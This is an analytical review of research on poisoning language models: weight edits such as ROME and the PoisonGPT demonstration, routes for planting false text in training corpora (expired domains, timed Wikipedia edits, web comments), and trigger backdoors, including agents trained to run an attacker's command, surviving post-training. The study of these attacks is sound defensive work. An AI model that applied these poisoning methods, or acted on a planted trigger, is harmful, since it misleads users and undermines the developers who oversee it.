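The benchmark results have weaknesses. A score of 99.6% on arithmetic problems is implausibly high for such a small model, and BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing would get about half right. Mao and colleagues' results for planting bias match those of Chen and colleagues to the last decimal, so they aren't a second test. Chen and colleagues also found that one biased sentence affects answers about other groups, which is evidence against stealth because an operator who ran a bias test might notice the change.

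So general tests are unlikely to reveal an edit, though anyone who checks the subject closely is more likely to notice it. Few people will check that closely, which helps the attacker. Even users who spot a wrong answer may blame the model's poor performance, as Youssef and colleagues point out, since unedited models also make many mistakes.

### "Edits" that leave the weights alone

Chen and colleagues also test in-context editing, which puts the false fact in the prompt, as do Mao and colleagues. Both groups count this as knowledge editing, but it changes no weights and is much closer to a poisoned document.

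The distinction matters for Mao and colleagues' claim that advanced models such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 are highly vulnerable. They tested those models only with in-context methods, and the models accepted the planted fact more than 90% of the time. Those results don't show how easily someone could edit the models' weights, and an outsider couldn't edit GPT-4's because OpenAI has not released them.

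Mao and colleagues also group a method called WISE with the in-context methods. WISE scored 100% for both success and locality on Llama 3, but Youssef and colleagues class it as memory-based, meaning it stores new facts separately. Its scores and those of the in-context methods should not count as evidence about edits like ROME's.

### How an edited model reaches users

The simplest way to distribute an edited model is to offer it as an improvement. Youssef and colleagues imagine an attacker who uploads a model that is better at summarising news but also contains a few planted facts. Repositories don't check whether an uploaded model was trained the way its author describes. An attacker can also copy a known developer's name or take over an abandoned one.

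An edit could also be distributed in an adapter, a small file of extra weights, such as those LoRA produces, that a user adds to a model she already has. A ROME edit would fit easily because it consists of one column and one row. In GPT-J, these contain about 20,000 numbers in total, while the matrix they change has about 67 million entries. The user could download the model from its real developer, confirm that the file is genuine, and then add the false fact herself by loading the adapter.

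To edit the weights of a model that its developer keeps private, an attacker must be an insider or break in. Youssef and colleagues think developers' expertise makes them unlikely victims of an edited download, except when the attacker is one of their own employees.

A malicious edit can also affect people who have never run the edited model. A journalist who uses the model to help write an article may pass the false fact on to readers. Youssef and colleagues describe an experiment in which unedited models began to repeat the planted claims in conversations with edited ones. The claims lasted longer when the models could retrieve earlier conversations, so a weight edit can also lead to poisoned text in somebody else's document store.

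### PoisonGPT

In 2023 the security company Mithril Security put an edited model on Hugging Face to demonstrate such an attack. Huynh and Hardouin explain in *PoisonGPT* that they downloaded GPT-J from its developer, EleutherAI, and used ROME to make it name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They uploaded the result under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Their example of a victim was a school that uses the model to teach history.

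EleutherAI's real account was never at risk, because only its administrators could upload to it. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the company's page had a notice that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but the notice left out the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the page after the company revealed what it had done.

Huynh and Hardouin said the edit would be very hard to detect, because the model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%. But ToxiGen concerns toxic language, so changing one fact about the Moon landing was unlikely to affect the score. They also said the model stayed accurate on everything except the planted claim. ToxiGen couldn't establish that, and Mao and colleagues' locality results make it doubtful. Mithril Security was preparing to launch a tool for proving where a model came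 from, so it had a commercial interest in raising alarm.

PoisonGPT showed that a small team could edit a popular model with public software and publish it where others might download it. The account gives no figures for how many people used the model or believed its answer.

### Has anyone done this outside research?

None of these works documents a malicious factual edit outside research. The cases Youssef and colleagues review are all experiments, and PromptRiskDB classifies the *PoisonGPT* episode as an "exercise". Chen and colleagues "anticipate" that people have already misused editing methods on open models, but give no example.

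The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that malicious weight edits haven't happened. A planted fact looks like an ordinary error, and a victim would have little reason to investigate. Still, fraudsters and propagandists have left plenty of traces on the open web, where they can reach users of popular chatbots without persuading anybody to download an edited model. For most of them, editing weights probably wouldn't be worth the effort.

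### Why not simply fine-tune the model?

Anyone who can edit the weights can also train them further. If ordinary fine-tuning plants a false fact as well as editing does, editing methods add little to the danger.

Chen and colleagues' results give this objection some support. They compared ROME with fine-tuning that changed only one layer and stopped early to limit the damage. The table shows how often each method produced the planted answer to a common-sense question when the question used the subject's original name and when it used a different one.

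| Model | ROME, original name | Fine-tuning, original name | ROME, other name | Fine-tuning, other name |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 88% | 72% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85% | 29% | 55% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 73% | 35% | 53% | 22% |
| Alpaca 7B | 45% | 78% | 23% | 59% |
| Vicuna 7B | 75% | 71% | 49% | 53% |

Mao and colleagues compared ROME with fine-tuning on five models and found that neither was better on every measure. ROME was better at planting the false fact in all five models, but fine-tuning was better at carrying it over to other names in three of them. On multi-hop questions, fine-tuning reached 37% with Llama 3, against ROME's 21%, and 44% with Qwen2.5, against 18%, while ROME was slightly ahead on the other three models. On Llama 3, fine-tuning changed general benchmark scores as little as ROME did.

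Editing's main advantage for an attacker is that it takes less data and time than fine-tuning. Li and colleagues put a backdoor in GPT-2 XL in two minutes with 15 examples, while fine-tuning the whole model on 67,349 examples took more than two hours. That fine-tuning also cut the model's score on an unrelated reading test from 44.5% to 31.6%, whereas the edit left it at 44.3%. Fine-tuning on 1,500 examples took half an hour and still achieved 97% success, but it lowered the reading score by a similar amount. Chen and colleagues' gentler version of fine-tuning suggests that an attacker could avoid much of this damage, at least when planting a single fact.

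The objection is largely right for an attacker who plans to upload a model to a repository, since a few hours and a rented computer wouldn't deter them. Speed matters more to an insider or an intruder who has only a few minutes with the weights. Public software libraries with working editing code for many models also make the attack easier for people with little technical skill.

Editing could be less practical on larger models, but none of these studies edited a model with more than 8 billion weights, a limit Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their own work. Some single edits with the original version of ROME have also made a model produce nonsense. Youssef and colleagues reply that later versions largely fix this, and an attacker could test the model before releasing it anyway.

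The choice also depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. A quick edit may be enough to make it answer "Hale" to a direct question. If the falsehood has to hold up in other contexts, Slocum and colleagues' results are a reason to train on many false documents instead.

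## How tainted text gets into a training corpus

An outsider who wants a model to learn that Hale is Norvane's chief executive has to get that false claim into a developer's training data without having access to it. He might post the claim in a comment under an article about Norvane. The comment reaches the corpus only if a crawler fetches the page, the extraction software keeps the comment, and the page passes every later filter.

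### From web page to training set

The large AI companies publish little about how they prepare their training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is much more detailed. Most of the models' training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. The table shows how many documents remained after each step of the preparation.

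| Step | Documents left |
|---|---:|
| Pages taken from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

First, a program strips out menus and code and keeps the readable text. Rules then remove pages from blocklisted sites, pages that are very short or very long, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition. A classifier keeps only English pages. After deduplication, another classifier, trained on chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as examples of good text, scores each page for quality. High-scoring pages may appear several times in the training mix and low-scoring ones not at all, but none of these steps checks whether a page's statements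 are true.

Deduplication makes it harder to taint a corpus by repeating the same text. The Pravda network, which mostly republishes other people's articles, would probably lose many of its copies at this step. But when the software finds a group of near-copies, it keeps the one the crawler fetched most recently. This favours corrected pages over old ones. It could also favour a recently fetched copy of a news story in which someone has replaced Ruiz with Hale, though this is an inference from the rule, not a measured effect.

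### Expired domains and timed edits

Research on poisoning long assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) was the first to show in practice how an outsider could do this, using two weaknesses.

The first weakness affects datasets that are only lists of web addresses, usually of images with captions. Everyone who uses such a list has to download the content themselves. If a domain on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and replace the content. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets. They bought some of these domains and returned an error message to every request. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

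They also tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images for each of ten targets. A model trained on the altered copy mislabelled six of the ten. They looked for signs that somebody had already carried out such an attack and found none.

The second weakness is in Wikipedia's snapshots, the periodic copies that Wikipedia asks developers to use instead of crawling the live site. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when the copying software reached it. The software starts on a published date and copies articles in order, so an attacker can usually predict when an article will be copied to within about half an hour.

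Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit history that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the English Wikipedia snapshot, and between about 1% and 25.3% in other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they expected that blocks on suspicious accounts would keep anyone from poisoning so many articles. Blocks matter less to someone who wants to change only Norvane's article. That person would have about a one in fifteen chance of success and could try again at the next snapshot.

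### What has changed since 2023

Six of the image datasets now publish a hash for each image. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does, so a downloader can reject anything that differs from the original. This check blocks the expired-domain attack but also discards a lot of good data, because sites often resize or re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original file. Three newer datasets came out without hashes even after Carlini and colleagues first published their findings.

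One proposal for Wikipedia is to copy the articles in random order. Another is to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, acknowledged the problem.

Wikipedia is also a very small part of a modern training corpus. In the *Olmo 3* mix, it and its sister site Wikibooks supply 0.04% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), while Common Crawl supplies 76%. The defences above don't work for Common Crawl, because an ordinary web page has no trusted original to compare it with and nobody reviews changes to it.

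### The odds for one comment

In 2026 researchers estimated how often text planted on ordinary web pages would reach a corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, call their method HALFLIFE. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

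The researchers sampled 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and looked for comment sections. In saved copies of the pages that had one, they replaced real comments with their own, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran the altered copies through the Olmo 3 tools. The table shows each of the three parts of the filtering separately.

| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---:|---:|
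| Page accepts comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes English filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three shares multiply to 5.5%, so the whole calculation is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Deduplication made no difference.

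At a success rate of about 0.13% per placement, an attacker who needs 250 documents in the corpus must attempt roughly 190,000 placements, which is feasible for automated software. Graf and colleagues took the figure of 250 from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), where that many documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

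Most of those attempts would be on pages with no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need only 250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300 comments. However, in a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 (23%) allowed posting without an account. If that share applied to the main sample, the inclusion rate would fall to 0.03% and the number of attempts would rise to about 820,000.

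The number of documents needed is also uncertain. Souly and colleagues' backdoor made a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, many times the length of these comments. The HALFLIFE calculation doesn't show that 250 short comments would be enough to make a model say "Hale".

### What the simulation left out

Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own installations of WordPress, the most common blogging software, because posting on real websites could have harmed the sites and their users. The installations allowed anonymous comments, and the estimate doesn't account for spam filters or moderators. It also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so it doesn't account for the chance that the crawler won't return while the comment is still there. These choices make the attack look easier than it would be.

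The figures for extraction and filtering are more reliable because they come from running real tools on real pages, though they cover only one developer's pipeline. The page seems to affect whether text passes the filters more than the comment does, since pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time and pages with planted ones passed 5.5% of the time. Survival didn't rise significantly when the researchers had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds to get them past the filters, and the comments that passed included one claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia.

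An attacker who chose well-written English pages would presumably beat the average, since 60% of the pages that reached the English filters failed there.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in the Olmo 3 collection (0.067%). The 0.13% figure assumes that the attacker comments on every page in the crawl that accepts comments, so it is an upper limit, not an estimate of what a real campaign would achieve.

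### Why advertisements don't get through

Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in the same crawl. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. Online advertising might otherwise be an easier way to get tainted text into a corpus, because anyone can pay to put text on thousands of other people's pages.

When someone opens a page, code in the page runs an auction and loads the winning advertisement. Common Crawl saves the page without running that code, so it doesn't capture the advertisement. Some other crawlers do run the code, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most advertising slots filled, but 76% of them held a separate document in a frame, which browsers keep apart from the page's own text. About 6% of the slots contained text in the page itself. In those the researchers inspected,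 the text was either topic links that Google had generated or stray code, and advertisers had written none of it.

This result covers only ads that networks place automatically. A sponsored article is part of the page's own text, so a crawler would save it like any other article. But a site's owner has to accept each one, so it is hard to place many of them.

### Real tainted text in real corpora

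Some people already feed bad text to crawlers as a protest against AI companies. Poison Fountain is an online service that generates plausible but faulty text and code, which website owners can serve to crawlers in place of their real pages. Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 564 distinct documents from such tools in the Common Crawl archives for January to June 2026.

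A search of part of FineWeb, a public training dataset built from earlier crawls, found one Nepenthes page. It included the phrase "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence. Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in the period searched, so the filters removed nearly all of them.

Zhang and colleagues ran text from Poison Fountain through three public pipelines to see what the filters respond to. About 70% of the texts in a sample they checked by hand contained errors such as invented facts or broken logic. The table shows the share of documents that passed the filters.

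| Type of text | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poison Fountain text | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 55.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The faulty text passed the C4 and FineWeb filters more often than ordinary web pages did, mainly because only 28% of the ordinary pages were in English. DCLM removed almost all the genuine documentation along with the faulty text, which limits its value as a defence. Most of the faulty text that the pipelines rejected broke the same rule, which requires most words on a page to contain a letter. Technical writing often breaks that rule whether or not it is accurate.

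Small formatting changes had large effects on filtering. The researchers built their own maze of nonsense pages, and 92% of the pages passed FineWeb's filters. When the researchers removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, only 16% passed.

Filters for code did no better. A public code-filtering pipeline passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The share of Poison Fountain's code with defects stayed at about two-thirds after filtering.

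The makers of these tools ran the websites that Common Crawl captured, and they had announced them publicly. They wanted to spoil training data in general, which is easier than planting a particular fact. But these filters would be even less likely to reject a page for a short, grammatical statement that Hale runs Norvane than for the nonsense.

### Rewriting by another model

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on poisoned pages that had already passed the filters, with 257 to 310 pages of each kind. They asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

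| Planted text | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---:|
| Trigger followed by gibberish | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeated instruction | 1.0% |
| Trigger attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than its rival | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing keeps a text's meaning but changes its wording, so it tends to remove gibberish, as well as backdoor triggers, which are usually exact strings with no meaning. The harmful answers survived 70% of the time, but mostly without their trigger. Paraphrasing therefore removes most backdoors of this kind but keeps about two-thirds of plausible false claims. It would have erased nearly all of the gibberish in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

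The surviving claims were opinions, such as that Boeing is better than Airbus, so they contained little for GPT-4o-mini to correct. It might be more likely to correct a checkable falsehood about a famous company, but it would probably not detect that "Hale" was wrong for an obscure one like Norvane. If the 65.3% applied to the Norvane claim, an attacker would need about 290,000 random attempts to get 250 copies into a rewritten corpus.

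### How continued pretraining changes the odds

The figures so far describe corpora for training a model from scratch. A corpus for continued pretraining is smaller, newer and often narrower. None of these studies followed planted text into such a corpus, so the effect of each difference is partly inferred.

A fixed set of poisoned documents makes up a larger share of a smaller corpus. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the data for their largest model. In an update of one billion tokens, they would make up 0.042%, about 260 times as much. It is less clear whether the larger share helps the attacker. Souly and colleagues measured backdoors and found that success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share. Share probably matters more for "Hale", which has to compete with accurate text, but that is an inference.

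Wikipedia text collected soon after publication will contain more vandalism than text collected later, because editors need time to remove it. The best measurement comes from Carlini and colleagues, who found that of the edits that were eventually reversed, about half were undone within five minutes and 90% within a day. It's reasonable to expect the same pattern on news sites and forums, but their corrections may be much slower, and nobody in these studies timed them.

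A fixed number of poisoned pages makes up a larger share of a narrow collection than of a broad one. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes building a new German-language model for phones rather than continuing to pretrain an existing one, reports that filtering cut one crawl from 2.3 billion pages to 1.87 million. In that collection, 250 poisoned pages would be about one in 7,500, compared with one in 39 million in the Olmo 3 web collection.

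But two inferences suggest that a narrow corpus is also easier to defend in some ways. First, untargeted text is less likely to get in. Fewer than 1% of the pages in that crawl passed the German filter, so comments scattered across random English pages would almost never be included. The attacker would have to write in the right language, and probably on the right subject. Second, a developer with two million documents can afford to have a language model check each one, which would be very expensive for ten billion.

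An attacker probably has the best chance when a developer updates a model on recent news. If the developer collects last month's business pages and only a dozen mention who runs Norvane, 15 pages naming the wrong person would outnumber them.

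## What tainted training text does to a model

If all 27 of those pages reach the corpus, 15 naming Hale and 12 naming Ruiz, the model's answer will depend on how training turns sentences into probabilities and on any later training.

### How a false sentence moves the odds

Given the text "The chief executive of Norvane is", the model scores every possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities. Each training step raises the score of the word that comes next in the training text.

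The size of the adjustment depends on how surprising the word was. If p is a word's current probability and η is a small step size, training pushes the scores roughly as follows:

- the word on the page goes up by η(1 − p)
- every other word goes down by ηp

Suppose the model gives the right answer, Ruiz, a probability of 60%, Hale 10% and all other words 30%, and η is 0.1. A page naming Hale raises Hale's score by 0.09 and lowers Ruiz's by 0.06, which narrows the gap between them by 0.15. A page naming Ruiz widens the gap by only 0.05, so at these probabilities one false page cancels three true ones. A high probability on the right answer therefore doesn't protect the model by itself, because training adjusts the scores more when a word is unexpected.

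This advantage shrinks as "Hale" becomes less surprising. If Ruiz and Hale are the only candidates, p is Hale's probability and a share ρ of the pages names Hale, the pushes balance when

ρ(1 − p) = (1 − ρ)p, which gives p = ρ

If 15 of the 27 pages named Hale, the model would end up giving Hale a probability of about 56%. This is only a guide, since real training changes weights that many sentences share and usually stops long before the opposing updates balance. But it shows that the pages about Norvane's chief executive matter much more than the size of the rest of the corpus.

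### Measuring the preference

The log-likelihood difference shows which of two answers a model favours, and by how much:

ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

A positive ΔLL means that the true answer is more probable than the false one. With Ruiz at 60% and Hale at 10%, ΔLL is the natural logarithm of 6, or about 1.79. ΔLL equals the gap between the two scores, so the first page naming Hale would lower it to about 1.64. The model would still answer "Ruiz", and someone who checked only its answers would see no change.

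The log-probability of an answer with several tokens is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Longer answers are at a slight disadvantage, because each extra token makes the whole answer less probable.

### Facts with nothing to back them up

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, used this measure to study how repeated falsehoods affect facts a model already knows. They took 52 questions, such as the capital of France or the fastest animal, and paired each right answer with a plausible wrong one (Marseille, tiger). They wrote up both versions in styles such as news stories, forum posts and encyclopedia entries, then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, further on these texts alone. The table shows how often the models then gave the false answer.

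| Share of texts with the false answer | Models' answers that were false |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract states that "moderate poisoning (50–100%)" flips over 55% of responses, but at 50% poisoning the actual figure was a third or less.

Typically, between 25% and 35% of the answers matched neither version. If we leave these out, the results come fairly close to p = ρ, meaning that the models largely reproduced the mixture they had just been trained on. With 10% false texts, for example, the 3B model gave 8% false answers and 64% true ones, so 11% of its clear answers were false. It is more worrying that so little text was enough to displace facts as familiar as the capital of France. By the paper's settings, training covered about 12 million tokens, or some 240,000 per fact.

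The experiment removed all the indirect support for well-known facts that a real update would include. A developer's corpus covers thousands of subjects, and much of it provides this kind of support. For example, a page about the French parliament makes "Paris" more likely even if it doesn't include the fact that Paris is the capital.

The narrow training itself also damaged the models. After a few hundred steps, they could still produce fluent explanations for their false answers, such as that helium's atomic number is 4 because it has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps, many explanations broke down into repetition or forum chatter, while the false answers remained. The 3B model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 53% to between 37% and 41%. Churina and colleagues attribute this drop to the false texts, but a 3B model trained only on true versions lost about as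 much. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, hardly changed, so that test would not have revealed the false facts.

The planted answers carried over only partly to Russian. When questioned in that language, the models gave fewer right answers than before, but their errors were more often unclear replies than the planted falsehood.

### Sudden flips in the last layers

The answers tended to stay the same for a long stretch of training and then change quickly. When all the texts were false, the answers had visibly shifted after about 1,000 of the 12,000 steps. The paper equates this with 100,000 tokens, but at its stated 1,024 tokens per step, the total would be about a million.

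Part of this abruptness comes from counting only which answer is ahead. If ΔLL falls steadily from 3 to −3, the preferred answer still changes only once, when ΔLL crosses zero. But the scores also moved fastest early on. In the 3B model, the right answer led by an average of 0.5 after 100 steps and trailed by 4.8 after 1,161. The remaining 10,000 or so steps only widened that gap to 7.3.

Churina and colleagues used the logit lens to find where in the network the change occurred. This technique applies the model's final output step to its internal state at each earlier layer, showing which answer is ahead there. The 3B model has 36 layers, and when at least half of the texts were false, the false answers overtook the correct ones in roughly the last dozen. On the question about the fastest animal, the corrupted model favoured "cheetah" until about layer 28, then switched to "tiger".

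The paper suggests that the training may have damaged the model's final selection of an answer while leaving much of its stored knowledge intact. The evidence for this is fairly weak because, averaged over all the questions, the middle layers showed almost no preference even near the start of training, so there was little to reverse. The result also doesn't contradict the work behind ROME, which traced facts to the middle layers. That work examined the model's state at the end of the subject's name, while this paper applied the logit lens to the state at the end of the question.

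The researchers also tried activation patching, which copies an internal state from a clean version of the model into the corrupted one and lets the remaining layers run. This made the model prefer the right answer again in up to 56.8% of cases. It worked best in the late layers, and less well the more strongly the model favoured the falsehood. Patching helps to locate a change but isn't much use as a repair, since anyone with a clean model could run that instead. A state taken from near the output already contains most of the clean model's answer, so we would expect patching there to restore some right answers wherever the fact is stored.

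### Why 250 documents can be enough

An outsider could slip a few documents into a large developer's corpus but could not make half of it false. To test something closer to this smaller attack, Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. In the standard runs, the smallest model was trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data, each with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

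The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. Halving or doubling the clean data for the two smaller sizes made little difference.

The balance p = ρ suggests why. The trigger appears only in the poisoned texts, so gibberish always follows it. For that context, ρ is 100% whether the rest of the corpus holds 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. More clean text adds no examples of the trigger followed by normal text, so the model only has to train on the pattern often enough to learn it.

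A second experiment was closer to continued pretraining. The team took saved checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B, an open model, and resumed training with some texts that switched from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. Training on more clean text beforehand did not protect the model against a new trigger.

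Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly. The attack worked nearly every time at first, and its success rate declined over at least 1,700 steps. The speed varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned samples, though they had too few runs to explain the pattern. Slow decline makes sense if clean text never contains the trigger, because the model is then never trained to respond to it differently. Developers can also try deliberate unlearning or go back to an older checkpoint, but unlike further training, neither happens by itself.

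### What survives post-training

Most people never use a model straight after pretraining. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations. Developers may follow this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. Some then add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks.

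Souly and colleagues did not assess whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In an appendix, they report that their pretraining attacks did not survive the simpler fine-tuning they tried. The 250 documents corrupted raw pretrained models, but the study doesn't show that users of a finished assistant would notice anything.

The results were more favourable to the attacker when Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, used much more poisoned text. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% (100 million tokens) came from the attacker, and then applied clean fine-tuning and DPO. They tested four kinds of corruption:

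- **Gibberish after a trigger** survived almost completely, and some models produced it for up to 100% of prompts. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally.
- **Repeating the private prompt after a trigger** also survived. In models with more than a billion weights, it revealed more of the prompt than a conventional extraction attack did on clean models.
- **Obeying harmful requests after a trigger** did not measurably survive. The trigger often made the models incoherent, but no less safe.
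- **Preferring one product, or one false claim, over another** survived, and needed no trigger.

The last attack comes closest to implanting a false fact. After post-training, one 7B model said that Texas is slightly smaller than California and made up areas for both states to support the claim. But Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect compared with a clean model, so the term includes weak effects. The amount of poisoned text was also very large. The poisoned conversations used only 40 prompts for each comparison, so filling 100 million tokens must have meant repeating them hundreds of times.

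The team reduced the amount of tainted text only for the gibberish attack, which still clearly survived at 0.001% of the data. The experiments therefore don't show how little text could plant a lasting false preference.

### A preference that fades

Graf and colleagues, who estimated the odds of getting a comment into a corpus, also pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text containing small amounts of planted comment text that praised Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a new sentence favouring the praised company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

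The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to that score, before and after clean supervised fine-tuning, when it made up 0.1% of the training data. Some of the planted text imitated a chat with an assistant, and some was plain text with no labels.

| Model's weights | Chat style, before | Chat style, after | Plain text, before | Plain text, after |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
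| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +17.7 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +19.4 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +19.6 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +17.4 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +18.2 | −0.3 |

Before fine-tuning, the planted text had about the same effect at every model size. Fine-tuning left 40% of the chat-style effect in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. In the two largest models, it left almost none of the effect of the plain-text version, which a real comment would most resemble.

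These results are less reassuring than they look. The researchers tested the pretrained models in the same format as the planted text but the fine-tuned ones in a chat format, so the change of format may explain some of the drop. They also used only 20 new sentences for each pair of names, which makes it hard to tell a shift of two or three points from noise.

It is also unexplained why Graf and colleagues' results differ from Zhang and colleagues'. Both teams planted preferences with 0.1% of the data, but the effects lasted in Zhang and colleagues' study and mostly faded in Graf and colleagues'. The studies used different models, fine-tuning data and numbers of comparisons. If Graf and colleagues' pattern holds in larger models, ordinary post-training may remove much of a planted opinion without anyone intending it.

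### When the model can act

A backdoor can also make a model take an action rather than give a wrong answer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text so that a trigger would make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. All later training, including supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, was clean.

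The backdoor survived all three stages, though it rarely showed until fine-tuning had taught the pretrained model to work as an agent. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest agent, with 4 billion weights, ran the command on about 92% of prompts after fine-tuning and 93% after the last stage. With the other kind, the rate after the last stage was about 10%. These rates count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so a single attempt would succeed less often. The agents almost never ran the command on prompts without a trigger, and they scored as well as clean agents on tests of ability.

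The backdoor worked much less often when less of the text was poisoned. In single runs with the less effective trigger, cutting the poisoned share from 0.1% to 0.01% reduced the success rate from 20% of prompts to 0.8%. The rate was slightly higher, 1.4%, at a share of 0.0005%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise.

In this study larger models were more vulnerable. With the stronger trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13% at 0.6 billion weights to 93% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues, however, found that larger models kept less of what the attacker had planted. The difference may come from what clean post-training teaches. Examples of balanced answers counteract a bias towards Boeing, even if they never mention aircraft, but clean examples do little to remove a trigger that they don't contain. Neither study tested that explanation, and neither used a model close to the size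 of a 2026 frontier system.

### Three ways to state a dose

These experiments measure poison in different units. Suppose an attacker adds 250 pages falsely naming Hale, each 400 tokens long, to a corpus of 100 billion tokens, so that they make up 0.0001% of it. If 12 other pages correctly name Ruiz, 95% of the pages on the question are false. If 10,000 pages name Ruiz, only 2.4% are false. The model would probably answer "Hale" in the first case and "Ruiz" in the second, although the number of false pages and their share of the corpus are the same in both.

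Adding 900 billion tokens about cookery and football to a 100-billion-token corpus would cut the false pages' share of it to a tenth, without changing their number or the ratio of false pages to true ones. That ratio is also an incomplete measure. It is the same for 250 false pages against 12 true ones as for 2.5 million against 120,000, but the larger set would give the model far more training on the question.

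Even document counts aren't directly comparable across experiments, because documents differ in length. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment contained about as many tokens as the 2,500 in Hu and colleagues' smallest dose. The table compares five experiments by the amount of planted text. Most of the token counts are calculated from the papers' settings.

| What the text planted | Planted tokens | Share of the training text | Effect |
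|---|---:|---:|---|
| A false answer to a known fact (0.5–7B models) | 240,000 per fact | 100%, over all facts | More than 55% of answers false; no post-training tested |
| Gibberish after a trigger (13B) | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Reliable before post-training |
| A command after a trigger (4B) | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts after post-training |
| A preference between two brands (1.3B) | 520,000 | 0.001% | Up 11 points before fine-tuning, 2 after |
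| Gibberish after a trigger (0.6–7B) | 1 million | 0.001% | Clear effect after post-training |

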